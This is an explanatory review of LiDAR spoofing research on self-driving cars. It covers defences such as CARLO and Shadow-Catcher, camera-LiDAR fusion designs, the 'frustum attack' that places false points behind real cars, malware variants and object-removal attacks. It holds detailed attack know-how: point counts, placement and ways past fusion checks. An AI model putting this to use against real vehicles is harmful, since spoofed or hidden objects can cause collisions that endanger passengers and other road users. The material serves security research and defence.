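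The expected length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

l = d × h / (H − h)

Here *d* is the distance to the far side of the object, *h* is its height and *H* is the height of the LiDAR. If the sensor is 1.8 m above the road and the far end of a 1.5 m high car is 10 m away, the shadow is 50 m long. Shadow-Catcher examines only the layer of the shadow just above the ground, which excludes most points from taller objects farther back. It gives more weight to points near the object or the middle of the shadow, since a few stray points at the edges are normal. If the weighted score is too high, it marks the object as suspicious.

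In tests with false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones. The researchers reported an effective range of about 10 m. Beyond that distance the point cloud is thinner, and because each injected point also removes the real point behind it, 200 false points could leave a convincing shadow.

Hallyburton and colleagues got weaker results when they rebuilt Shadow-Catcher. They note that the original tests used KITTI's hand-marked boxes for real objects, whereas a car has only the less accurate boxes from its detector. The original researchers had also tuned the method on the data they used to test it. Their rebuilt versions of CARLO and SVF, however, performed about as well against nearby false cars as Sun and colleagues had reported.

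All three defences were designed for an attacker who could inject at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that if an attacker could inject around 1,500, the detector arguably could not tell the false car from a real one, and braking would then be the safer choice. Researchers injected more than 1,500 points on the VLP-16 in 2023, although timing randomisation on newer sensors makes it much harder to arrange the points into a car.

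### Two weaknesses in CARLO

Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO's protection against false cars depends heavily on distance. Sun and colleagues had tested it with false cars 5 to 8 m away. At 30 m, attacks succeeded nearly as often with CARLO as without it, and with 200 false points, CARLO was hardly better than random guessing at telling real cars from false ones. This is unsurprising, because a real car at 25 to 30 m in the KITTI dataset returns only 117 points on average, so an attacker with 200 doesn't need to rely on a suspiciously sparse pattern. A false car at that distance may not cause immediate braking, but it can appear to approach over the following frames.

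The second weakness lets an attacker make CARLO, a defence against false positives, reject real cars. If false points appear behind a real car, the beams seem to have passed through it, so CARLO may reject it as false. The points need no particular pattern, and 200 of them made CARLO reject more than 40% of real cars at 50 m. The resulting false negative could lead to a collision.

Hau and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack on Shadow-Catcher. When Shadow-Catcher finds a suspicious shadow, it checks how the points in the shadow are clustered, to distinguish a false object from a real one whose shadow an attacker has filled with points. The researchers calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to defeat this check. Even so, all three defences do much worse against false points that match the camera image.

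Later work also uses information from earlier frames. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) checks whether clusters of points remain consistent from one frame to the next, so it depends less on the detector's boxes. On nuScenes, it caught more than 85% of spoofed objects with a false positive rate below 10%, and outperformed CARLO.

### Are newer detectors harder to fool?

The detectors in the 2019 to 2022 studies are now old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine models published between 2021 and 2026 on recordings from Waymo's public dataset. They simulated false cars using the points of real ones, and removed any false point that a real object would have hidden. Each false car lasted about three seconds.

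The success rate ranged from 7% to 54%, depending on the detector, the number of points and how the false car moved. With 100 to 200 points, it was between 7% and 23%, far below the 80% or more that Sun and colleagues reported with fewer points. The two results are not directly comparable because the newer study generally placed its false cars farther away and counted a success only if the detected box overlapped the intended one by at least 0.7. Sun and colleagues counted any sufficiently confident vehicle detection at the target location.

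More accurate detectors were often easier to fool. In the hardest setting, with 500 to 1,000 points and a false car that stayed in one place on the road, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against CenterPoint, the least accurate of the nine detectors on normal data, and 54% of the time against MSF-8f, one of the most accurate. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020, when PointPillars and PointRCNN became more vulnerable as their accuracy improved during training. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all the false cars, because for most detectors at least a fifth of the false cars scored above 0.7.

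Zhang and colleagues think a common training method causes detectors to mistake injected points for cars. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from some scenes and paste them into others, often without checking whether the resulting occlusion is realistic. The pasted cars look much like injected ones, and the detector learns to identify them as cars.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers suspected that detectors which use several frames might be carrying false points forward in memory. They therefore gave a single-frame detector a different kind of memory, one that compares each new scan with what the detector predicts. Removal attacks then became slightly less successful, but injection attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings. The researchers concluded that errors building up in memory were unlikely to be the main cause, which left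 training as the better explanation. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test this more directly.

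## Why does a camera catch a false object placed in empty road?

A fake car injected into the LiDAR data has a definite position, so software can work out which part of the camera image a real car there would fill. If that part shows only tarmac, the camera data conflicts with the LiDAR data. Several fusion designs then drop the object, while others keep it, depending mostly on how they incorporate the camera data.

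### Where a LiDAR point lands in the image

The LiDAR and the camera sit in different places on the car, so the software first converts each point from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's:

p(camera) = R p(LiDAR) + t

Here R is the rotation between the two sensors and t is the offset between them. Engineers measure both when they calibrate the car. The software then applies the pinhole formula for a simple camera and adds the position of the image centre (u₀, v₀) to get pixel coordinates:

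u = u₀ + fX / Z, v = v₀ + fY / Z

Here X is positive to the right, Y is positive downwards, and *f* is in pixels.

Suppose the image is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, *f* is 1,000 pixels, and the camera is 0.3 m directly below the LiDAR and faces the same way. The LiDAR reports a point 20 m ahead, 2 m to the left and 0.8 m below itself. That point is 0.5 m below the camera, so X = −2, Y = 0.5 and Z = 20. It appears in the image at u = 960 − 100 = 860 and v = 540 + 25 = 565, slightly below and to the left of the centre.

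The same calculation works for a whole object. With this camera, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high would fill about 257 by 214 pixels at a distance of 7 m. An image detector is unlikely to miss a car that large in daylight, so if the camera image shows empty road there, that is strong evidence that the LiDAR detection is false. At 60 m, the car would fill only about 30 by 25 pixels, and the camera software could plausibly miss it.

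Small calibration errors also matter more for distant objects. If the camera has turned by 5 milliradians (about 0.3°) since calibration, LiDAR points near the centre of the image land about 5 pixels from where they should. That hardly affects the comparison for a car at 7 m, but it is a sixth of the width of a car at 60 m. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment* (2024) shows LiDAR points out of place on the camera image for this reason, and reports better 3D detection after a learned correction. Any check that compares the two sensors must therefore tolerate some mismatch.

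### Three ways to combine the sensors

Hallyburton and colleagues divide camera-LiDAR fusion into cascaded, integrated and feature-level designs. An example can show how each handles a false object. A real car is 25 m ahead in the next lane, and a false one is 7 m ahead in the victim vehicle's lane, which is otherwise empty.

In a cascaded design, the software searches for objects in the LiDAR data only in regions where it has already detected one in the camera image. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (2017) introduced a well-known design of this kind. A network first draws 2D boxes around objects in the image. The software extends each box outwards into a frustum, the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects into that box, and collects the LiDAR points inside it. A second network uses those points to place a 3D box around the whole object, including the parts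 the sensor cannot see. In the example, the first network draws one box, around the real car, so the software examines one frustum. The false car's points lie outside that frustum, so the second network never receives them and cannot mistake them for a car.

An integrated design, also called late fusion, runs a complete detector on each sensor and matches the results. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, give the usual matching rule:

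IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

The software projects the LiDAR's 3D box b_L into the image, calculates its intersection over union with the camera's box b_C, and treats the two as one object if the result exceeds a threshold τ. The real car's two boxes overlap enough to match, but the false car's projected box has no match because it overlaps no camera box.

After matching, software that keeps only matched objects will drop the false car, while software that also keeps unmatched LiDAR detections, in case the camera has missed something real, may brake for it. Late fusion is popular partly because developers can adopt a better detector for one sensor without redesigning the rest, an advantage noted in *VaLID* (2024), which uses late fusion to verify detections. Baidu Apollo also uses late fusion, combining the detections during tracking.

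Feature-level fusion merges the data before the software has identified any objects. Networks convert each sensor's data into features, learned numbers that describe a small region. *BadFusion* (2024) describes a simple version called MVX-Net, which projects each LiDAR point into the image and appends the camera features from that location to the point. In the example, points on the real car carry features of paintwork and glass, while points on the false car carry features of tarmac. Real cars in the training data rarely look like that, so the network may give the false car a low score.

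Whether the camera catches a false object depends on what the fusion network has learned. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) notes that researchers consider the camera the less significant input in fusion models because the LiDAR already supplies abundant 3D information. A network that relies mainly on the LiDAR could still report a false object in an empty lane with high confidence.

### The first systematic test

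Several earlier papers had suggested that fusion would resist LiDAR spoofing, but Hallyburton and colleagues were the first to test this systematically, in a 2022 USENIX Security Symposium paper. They assumed an attacker who can inject up to 200 points into the LiDAR data, cannot interfere with the camera, and knows nothing about the victim's perception software.

In this part of the study, the researchers used naive spoofing, which injects points without regard to what the camera sees there. They followed the black-box method of Sun and colleagues, using the sparse point patterns of partly hidden KITTI cars. They injected 10 to 200 points, in steps of 10, and counted how often the detector reported the intended false car. The full study covers eight perception algorithms, three using only LiDAR and five using fusion.

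| Algorithm | Design | Result under naive spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR only, voxels | Consistently high success from 60 points |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR only, raw points | Consistently high success from 60 points |
| PIXOR | LiDAR only, bird's-eye view | Consistently high success from 60 points |
| Frustum PointNet | Fusion, cascaded | Generally below 5% |
| Frustum ConvNet | Fusion, cascaded | Generally below 5% |
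| AVOD | Fusion, feature-level | Generally below 5% |
| EPNet | Fusion, feature-level | Still vulnerable |
| Baidu Apollo | Fusion, integrated | Not reported |

The injected patterns fooled a LiDAR-only detector into reporting false cars 5 to 8 m ahead, so a weak attack alone does not explain the low success rates against three of the fusion models. For some fusion models, the rate was below 1%.

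The two cascaded models ignore a false object in empty road because they never examine points outside the camera boxes. The reason is less obvious for AVOD, which merges learned features and has no rule that requires the camera to agree. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes an analysis of AVOD in which a spoofing attack designed for LiDAR-only models failed because the camera channel corrected the error.

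EPNet also merges camera and LiDAR features, yet naive spoofing still worked against it. Hallyburton and colleagues believe this is because EPNet tends to report objects that do not exist. On KITTI scenes with no attack, nearly 40% of its detections were false positives, and it produced 2.2 times as many false positives as AVOD. A model that reports objects on such weak evidence may well report a sparse false car too. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by raising EPNet's confidence threshold until its false positive rate matched AVOD's. EPNet may also simply give the camera less influence over the final decision. Two models can therefore both merge camera and LiDAR features and still differ greatly in how well they resist the same attack.

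None of these models was built to detect spoofing. Frustum PointNets used camera boxes to apply a network that classifies point clouds to individual objects in a large scene. The protection is a by-product, and developers could lose it without noticing. A change that makes a model depend more on the LiDAR may improve its accuracy on a standard benchmark while reducing its resistance to false points.

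The protection also requires an image that contradicts the false points. KITTI's camera images were recorded in daytime, when a car a few metres ahead is easy to see. At night, a real unlit car may barely show in the image, and a lorry can hide a car from the camera while the roof-mounted LiDAR still reaches part of it. An object that appears in the LiDAR data but not in the image is therefore sometimes real. The missing result for Apollo is another significant gap, because without it there is no measured rate for naive spoofing against the integrated design.

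### Have newer fusion models kept this protection?

The fusion models in the 2022 study date from 2017 to 2020. The ATLAS benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes one later model, LoGoNet, from 2023. LoGoNet combines camera and LiDAR data twice. It first matches image features to LiDAR voxels across the whole scene. Then it divides each candidate 3D box into a grid, projects the centre of each grid cell into the camera images, and adds the image features at those points.

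The false cars existed only in the LiDAR data, so LoGoNet could have rejected them using the camera images. But it performed no better than CenterPoint, a 2021 detector that uses only LiDAR.

| False car | LoGoNet (camera and LiDAR) | CenterPoint (LiDAR only) |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 points, moves with the victim vehicle | 11% | 11% |
| 300–500 points, moves with the victim vehicle | 13% | 12% |
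| 500–1,000 points, moves with the victim vehicle | 12% | 10% |
| 100–200 points, fixed place on the road | 20% | 16% |
| 300–500 points, fixed place on the road | 36% | 30% |
| 500–1,000 points, fixed place on the road | 37% | 32% |

Even with 100 to 200 points, the success rates are well above the 5% that Frustum PointNet and AVOD generally stayed under. The attacker in the 2022 study could also inject that many points. ATLAS's strict overlap requirement would, if anything, have lowered these success rates.

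Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LoGoNet's design, which uses image features mainly to add detail to what the LiDAR has detected and never explicitly checks whether the two sensors' data match. If the false points look enough like a car, LoGoNet can still report one without clear evidence from the camera.

The copied cars that developers paste into training point clouds may also teach a fusion model to ignore the camera. If the same cars are missing from the images, the model trains on many cars that are labeled as real but that the camera does not show. The ATLAS experiments did not examine this.

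The comparison between LoGoNet and CenterPoint also has limits, because the two models differ in more than the camera. Against DSVT, a more accurate LiDAR-only detector, the densest false car succeeded 28% of the time when it moved with the victim vehicle, compared with 12% against LoGoNet. In the fixed position, it succeeded 37% of the time against both models. Testing LoGoNet with and without its camera input would show the camera's effect more clearly. ATLAS also placed its false cars without reference to the camera image, 15 to 20 m ahead in the simplest case. In busy traffic, some of them would have lined up with a real vehicle by chance and gained support from the camera.

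There appear to be no published results for naive LiDAR injection against BEVFusion or TransFusion, two influential fusion models from 2022. BEVFusion converts camera features into a bird's-eye view and merges them with LiDAR features. TransFusion proposes objects from LiDAR data, then refines them with image features. LoGoNet uses a similar order, so TransFusion could have the same weakness. One modern model is not enough to establish whether fusion in general has become easier to fool, but its result shows that adding a camera no longer guarantees the low rates found in the 2022 study.

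### LIFE, a deliberate consistency check

Developers can also compare the sensors explicitly, whichever fusion model they use. Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, proposed a system of this kind called LIFE, short for "LiDAR and Image data Fusion for detecting perception Errors". It requires a stereo pair of cameras and a LiDAR with a wide field of view. LIFE makes three checks before the perception software uses the data:

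- Object matching compares the objects found in the camera image with those found in the LiDAR data, as both appear from the front.
- The corresponding point method picks distinctive points in the camera images, calculates their 3D positions and looks for LiDAR measurements that agree.
- Sensor reliability evaluation uses machine learning to predict what a sensor should record, then compares the prediction with the actual data.

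A false car in an empty lane should fail the first check because the camera detects no matching object. According to *A Systematic Survey of Attack Detection and Prevention* (2022), LIFE can also detect a blinded camera, a saturated LiDAR and a sensor that has rotated out of position. LIFE reports the anomaly to the driving system, which still has to determine how to respond.

Liu and Park reported that LIFE detected naive spoofing well in their tests. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) independently rebuilt LIFE's object matching and reported a less favourable result. It studied cars that share sensor data, where a malicious car can send others a falsified point cloud. The rebuilt check caught around 80% of the attacks but also raised false alarms in 26% of normal cases. Those alarms came from ordinary detection errors. If either the camera software or the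 LiDAR software misses a distant car, the two lists of objects no longer match, and LIFE cannot distinguish this from an attack. Attacks on the road are presumably very rare, so with a false alarm rate of 26%, nearly every alarm would be false.

The setting differed from laser spoofing, and the researchers rebuilt only one of the three checks, using their own choice of networks, so the full system might do better. But changing the matching threshold would only reduce missed attacks at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse.

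Liu and Park identified a more basic failure of LIFE, which cannot detect a false object when most of the injected points are behind a real object or very close to one. Object matching compares positions in the image, where the false object overlaps the real one and appears to have a match. The stereo cameras could reveal the wrong distance, but the corresponding point method checks only a small set of points and may have none where the false object is. Hallyburton and colleagues built their frustum attack around this kind of placement. They did not test LIFE against the attack, but inferred that LIFE would miss it from how LIFE's three checks work and from the failure Liu and Park had reported.

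## How can false LiDAR points get past the camera check?

The camera exposes a false car in an empty lane because the image shows no car there. If the false points lie in the same direction as a real car, the image does show a car, and the check is much less likely to expose them. Hallyburton and colleagues designed the frustum attack to exploit this weakness. The attacker injects LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real object, in front of it or behind it, so that the points agree with the camera. The attacker has to know roughly where the target vehicle is, but doesn't have to interfere with the camera or know anything about the victim's perception software.

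### One camera box fits many distances

Because a single image fixes direction but not distance, a box in the image covers a different real width at every distance. If the box is *w* pixels wide, the width *W* that it covers at distance Z is

W = wZ / f

KITTI's colour camera has a focal length of about 721 pixels, so a car 1.8 m wide at 25 m produces a box about 52 pixels wide. At 32 m, the same 52 pixels span 2.3 m, and a second 1.8 m car would fit with about 25 cm to spare on each side. At 18 m, they span 1.3 m, so a car that wide would stick out. The frustum contains all of these cross-sections, from the camera outwards.

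An attacker spoofing LiDAR can change a point's distance but not its direction. This makes it harder to fake a car in an empty lane, but no harder to get past the camera check, because a point that moves along its beam stays in almost the same place in the camera image. If the camera and the LiDAR are 0.3 m apart, moving a point from 25 m to 32 m shifts it by only about 2 pixels.

Software that compares whole boxes is somewhat stricter, since a car farther away looks smaller. For two cars of the same size, one directly behind the other, the intersection over union of their image boxes is roughly

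IoU ≈ (Z(near) / Z(far))²

For cars at 25 m and 32 m, this gives 0.61. For cars at 50 m and 57 m, also 7 m apart, it gives 0.77. At a matching threshold of 0.5, each pair would count as a single object. The camera check therefore allows larger distance errors when the target is farther away.

### Why the fusion software accepts the points

In the previous section's example, a real car was 25 m ahead in the next lane and a false one was in the empty lane. Suppose the attacker instead puts the false points 7 m behind the real car.

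In a cascaded design such as Frustum PointNet, the real car's frustum now includes the false points, so the second network has to identify which points belong to the car. Frustum PointNet reports one object per camera box, so if it selects the false points, it misses the real car, and the result is a translation outcome.

In feature-level fusion, the false points are now combined with camera features of paintwork and glass instead of tarmac, like the points on cars that the network was trained on.

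The outcome is less certain in an integrated design, which matches finished detections. The false car's LiDAR box overlaps the camera's box, but the real car's LiDAR box overlaps it more. A matcher that pairs each camera box with only one LiDAR detection should therefore pair it with the real car, provided the LiDAR detector still reports that car. The false car would then remain only if the software keeps unmatched detections. The attack is more likely to work if the false points also cause the detector to miss the real car.

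Overlap rules of this kind are still in use. *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Autoware Universe, the current version of the Autoware driving stack. The software projects each cluster of LiDAR points into the image and labels the cluster as an object only if it overlaps a camera box by more than a threshold. A false cluster behind a real car could in principle satisfy this rule, but the paper's experiments covered only removal attacks.

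### Seventy-five million simulated attacks

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million frustum attacks on KITTI data, about 11 million for each of seven algorithms. The seven algorithms were the three LiDAR-only detectors and four of the five fusion models in their study. They tested the fifth fusion model, Baidu Apollo, separately in a driving simulation.

The researchers targeted, in turn, each vehicle that an algorithm detected under normal conditions. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them at many distances in front of and behind the target. In each case, they recorded whether the algorithm reported a false object at the injected points and whether it still detected the real vehicle.

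A vehicle counted as "attackable" if at least one of the combinations tried had the intended effect. By this measure, an attacker could create a false object in the frustum of nearly 100% of vehicles 15 to 40 m away, whichever algorithm the victim used. The figure stayed near 100% out to 60 m for six of the seven algorithms, but dipped between 40 and 60 m for Frustum ConvNet. Hiding the real vehicle was harder: at 35 m, an attacker could hide about half of all vehicles from each algorithm except EPNet, which was more resistant.

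Being attackable in this sense is very different from having a high average success rate. Suppose an attacker tries 500 settings on a vehicle, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so over 99% of vehicles would be attackable even though 99% of attempts fail. Similar settings tend to succeed or fail together, so the real numbers don't behave quite like this. But an attacker on the road can't try hundreds of settings on the same frame and keep the best. For the same reason, the near-100% figures are not directly comparable with the rates below 5% that three of the fusion models achieved against naive spoofing, which count every attempt.

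Success rates for individual settings suggest that the attack does not depend on rare combinations of settings. Most algorithms were vulnerable to false points at a range of distances in front of and behind the target. Success generally rose with the distance between the false points and the target, and levelled off as the number of false points grew. It was low when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two into one object.

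### How few points are enough?

For each attackable vehicle, the researchers recorded the smallest number of points that worked at any distance. These minimums averaged below 20 for nearly all algorithms and target distances, and two points were sometimes enough. Frustum PointNet generally needed more points than the others at intermediate distances, while PointPillars, PointRCNN and EPNet were among the easiest to fool. These numbers are the best case for the attacker because they exclude vehicles on which no attack worked and assume the most favourable distance for the rest. Nearly as many vehicles were attackable with 60 points as with 200.

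In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 points. The researchers added 20 false points in a random pattern around 7 m behind it, and Frustum PointNet placed its box around the false points and missed the real car. In another, a car 16 m away returned 492 points. Adding 65 false points moved its detected position to 20, 24 or 27 m, depending on where the researchers placed them.

The study does not establish why so few points can outweigh so many. It found that the shadow behind a real object was especially vulnerable, but left open whether the networks had overfitted to their training data or whether free space is a weakness in itself. One possible reason is that the shadow is normally empty, so a network may have seen few training examples with points there, and even a small cluster stands out.

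The pattern of the points also mattered little. Sun and colleagues had copied the points of partly hidden cars to fool LiDAR-only detectors, but in the frustum attack, randomly scattered points worked nearly as well as points copied from a car. This makes the attack easier to carry out with a real laser, whose points never land exactly where the attacker intends.

The frustum attack may also weaken timing randomisation, a protection in some newer sensors. Randomisation scatters false points along their beams, which ruins the shape of a false car but leaves each point's direction unchanged, so the points stay in the same frustum. Large enough timing errors would still spread the points too thinly to look like an object. There appears to be no published test of the attack against a sensor with this feature, so it is unclear how much protection remains.

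A false object behind a real car is not necessarily dangerous, because if the software still detects the real car, that nearer car will usually determine how the victim vehicle drives. The danger is greater when the false object replaces the real car or appears in front of it. The lower figures for hidden vehicles are therefore a better guide to the risk from points behind a target than the near-100% figures for false objects. Even a replaced car may matter little if the error lasts only one frame, and whether an attacker can sustain the error depends on the tracker.

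### Why defences against false cars miss the attack

CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher all look for signs that an object is not solid, such as beams passing through it or a missing shadow. False points behind a real car show few of these signs because the real car already blocks the beams.

CARLO first calculates the fraction of points that lie beyond the detected box. For 20 false points in an empty lane, this fraction is close to 1. When the false points are behind the car with 238 points, nearly all the other beams stop at that car, in front of the false box, so the fraction is close to 0, as it would be for a solid object. Shadow-Catcher has a similar problem, because the space behind the false object is already in the real car's shadow. In SVF's front view, the false points appear where there is a real car.

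Hallyburton and colleagues tested each of the three defences on nearly 25,000 attacks. Against CARLO, at least 99.7% of attacks succeeded with every algorithm except PIXOR, where 92.3% did. The researchers tested SVF only with PointPillars, and 90.3% of attacks succeeded. Shadow-Catcher stopped more attacks but also rejected most of the real objects.

| Algorithm | Attacks that evaded CARLO | Attacks that evaded Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
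|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

In every row, Shadow-Catcher was more likely to reject a real object than a false one. With Frustum PointNet, for example, it stopped 42% of the attacks but rejected 97% of the real objects, a rate that would make a car undrivable.

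However, these figures come from versions of the defences that the researchers rebuilt, since no source code was available. The CARLO and SVF results are fairly credible because the rebuilt versions performed like the originals against nearby naive attacks. The Shadow-Catcher result is less certain because its rejection rates are far above the 6.9% that Hau and colleagues reported. Their use of hand-marked boxes probably explains some of the gap, and differences between the original and the rebuilt version may also contribute.

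These tests also covered only false points behind the target. CARLO should catch points in front of the target more easily. If the 20 false points were in front of the car with 238 points, the beams that hit the real car would seem to have passed through the false object, and the fraction would be above 0.9. The evasion rates are therefore weak evidence about false objects in front of a real car, which are the ones most likely to cause sudden braking.

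### What the laser experiment demonstrated

The researchers also carried out the attack physically, using a laser and a VLP-16 sensor. They placed the laser behind a target car, in line with the sensor, and produced clusters of false points at different distances behind the car. They could move a cluster steadily away from the car or back towards it. In further runs, the target car moved while the sensor and laser stayed still.

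This confirmed that an attacker can put points into a real car's frustum and control their distance. The researchers say that Frustum PointNet would have reported the target at the position of the false points, but they did not measure how often fusion software accepts the points in the laser recordings. All the rates above come from points added to KITTI data by computer.

The victim's sensor never moved, either. To do serious harm, a real attack would need a moving victim, and the laser would have to follow the victim's sensor as the distance and angle changed. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had fully demonstrated this. Yoshida and colleagues report that a removal attack has since erased points ahead of vehicles travelling at 60 km/h. However, removing points is easier than placing them in a chosen frustum.

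The frustum attack is also limited by the need for alignment. Hallyburton and colleagues described five traffic situations for the attack and considered three of them feasible with existing technology, all with the laser in line with the victim and the target. They argued that this happens often because cars in the same lane tend to line up, but an attacker would still have to get into position and stay there. Better equipment may have relaxed this requirement for the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* later showed that points could be injected into that sensor across a wide arc, so false points no longer have to lie almost exactly in the attacker's direction. However, that study did not test the frustum attack.

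The VLP-16 is also an old model with no timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting. There is some doubt about how a real sensor would record the false points. According to a later study by several of the same researchers, one form of the attack assumed a LiDAR in dual-return mode, which records two echoes per beam and is uncommon in self-driving cars. In that mode, the sensor can report both a real car and a false point behind it in the same direction. In a single-return mode, each false point would replace a real one. This would hardly change the example above, where the real car would still have 218 of its 238 points, but it could affect attacks with more false points or on more distant cars.

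Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, said in Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022) that there was little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick individual cars on the highway. Pajic saw a much higher risk for military vehicles, which are more valuable targets, and for any fleet in which hackers could create the false points in software.

### The same attack through malware

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, studied spoofing by malware in the LiDAR. They assumed that the malware, much like an attacker with a laser, could change the distances the LiDAR reports but not the directions. It had no access to the camera or the driving software. It ran its own detector on the point cloud, picked a vehicle, erased it and redrew it nearer or farther away in the same directions.

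Only 57% of the malware's detections were correct. But because it waited for a target that it had detected steadily over several frames, it chose a real vehicle about 90% of the time. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need very accurate knowledge of the scene to find a usable frustum.

The tests covered whole driving sequences, 36 from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The victim's software combined PointPillars, a camera detector and a tracker called EagerMOT. An attack counted as successful if, in at least one frame, it changed the number of objects that a safety rule classed as dangerous. The frustum version succeeded in nearly 60% of cases, compared with 40% for a false object that took no account of the surroundings. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from the 2022 results, partly because the simpler attack already worked fairly often against this fusion design.

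These success rates are for fixed attack settings, so they are more informative than the share of attackable vehicles. But the 60% is not an estimate for laser spoofing, because malware can erase every point on the real car and doesn't have to aim, advantages a laser attacker can't count on.

The study also provides good evidence that the attack works because the camera data lacks distance. When the researchers replaced the flat camera boxes with 3D positions estimated from the same images, the increase in false tracks under attack fell to nearly 1%. However, real objects still went missing because the software discarded those on which the two sensors disagreed. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the study, adds that common fusion trackers take an object's 3D position mainly from the LiDAR.

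### Has anyone repeated it on newer fusion models?

No one appears to have independently replicated the laser-based frustum attack from 2023 to 2026, or published a test of it on BEVFusion, TransFusion or LoGoNet. The 2024 survey *Navigating Threats* bases its account of the attack on the 2022 study. The malware study is the closest follow-up, but it shares several authors with the original and uses PointPillars, which the first experiment also used.

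Several other studies are similar but do not test the same thing. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) added false LiDAR points to KITTI scenes to attack MVX-Net, a feature-level fusion model. It placed the points above a car to hide the car, rather than at a different distance in the same frustum. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) tested seven fusion models against five types of LiDAR attack, but its abstract does not mention the frustum attack. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang et al., 2025) attacked BEVFusion, but it digitally changed both the camera and the LiDAR data.

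The name "frustum attack" can also be misleading, because You and colleagues use it for a 2026 attack that hides objects from LiDAR-only detectors. Their frustum is the region in which the attacker disturbs the LiDAR points, and the attack doesn't involve a camera.

LoGoNet, a newer fusion model, had a weak result in the ATLAS benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that an attacker may not need to use a real car's frustum against models like it. This evidence is indirect, but it is the best available for a newer fusion model.

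## Which sensor does the car believe when camera and LiDAR disagree?

The frustum attack works because its false points agree with the camera image. Most other spoofing attacks leave the two sensors in conflict, and the fusion software then has to keep or drop an object that only one sensor detects. Dropping it defeats an injection attack but helps a removal attack, and keeping it does the opposite.

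### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

Suppose the LiDAR software reports an object with probability p(L) and the camera software with probability p(C), independently of each other. A rule that requires both sensors reports the object with probability

P(both) = p(L) × p(C)

and a rule that accepts either sensor does so with probability

P(either) = 1 − (1 − p(L)) × (1 − p(C))

The table applies these rules to three cases with illustrative numbers.

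| Case | LiDAR | Camera | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False car in an empty lane | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.804 |
| Real pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Real distant cyclist, no attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Requiring both sensors to detect an object almost eliminates the false car, but it guarantees that the vehicle misses the hidden pedestrian. Even when nobody is attacking, the vehicle misses 19% of the distant cyclists under this rule, compared with 10% using either sensor alone.

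It is a strong assumption that the two sensors err independently. Heavy rain can degrade both at once, and the frustum attack is designed to break independence. If the false points line up with a real car, the camera's probability of confirming the false object rises from 0.02 to something like 0.95, and the rule that requires both sensors reports the object with probability 0.76.

Some fusion designs roughly follow one of these rules, although nobody chose it as a security policy. A cascaded design requires evidence from both sensors because it looks for LiDAR points only inside the bounding boxes from the camera. Late fusion accepts an object detected by either sensor if it keeps unmatched detections.

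### Removal attacks on detectors

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) argues that hiding a real object is more dangerous than faking one. A fake object can make the car stop, but missing a real one is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

In a LiDAR's single-return mode, each false point replaces a real one, so an attacker who injects enough false points behind an object leaves few points inside its bounding box. The researchers picked up to 200 points at random and moved each back a random distance.

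They simulated this on 3,769 KITTI scenes with two detectors, PointRCNN and Point-GNN, which represents the point cloud as a graph. The table gives average precision for KITTI's moderate-difficulty category. Average precision is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones.

| Detector and object | No attack | 60 points moved | 200 points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
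| PointRCNN, cars | 78.6 | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| PointRCNN, pedestrians | 54.9 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| PointRCNN, cyclists | 56.3 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| Point-GNN, cars | 88.8 | 53.7 | 28.0 |
| Point-GNN, pedestrians | 70.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Point-GNN, cyclists | 64.4 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

When the attacker could move 200 points, both detectors found fewer than 25% of pedestrians and cyclists. Objects within about 11 m were harder to hide because they return more points. In the KITTI dataset, 200 points is less than half of the average pedestrian's points at 5 to 10 m, but enough to cover all of them at 20 to 25 m. Nearby objects are the most urgent, but a car at motorway speed has to start braking for objects much farther away.

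Both detectors use only LiDAR, so the experiment could not show whether a camera would have helped. Hau and colleagues said they were still exploring camera fusion as a defence.

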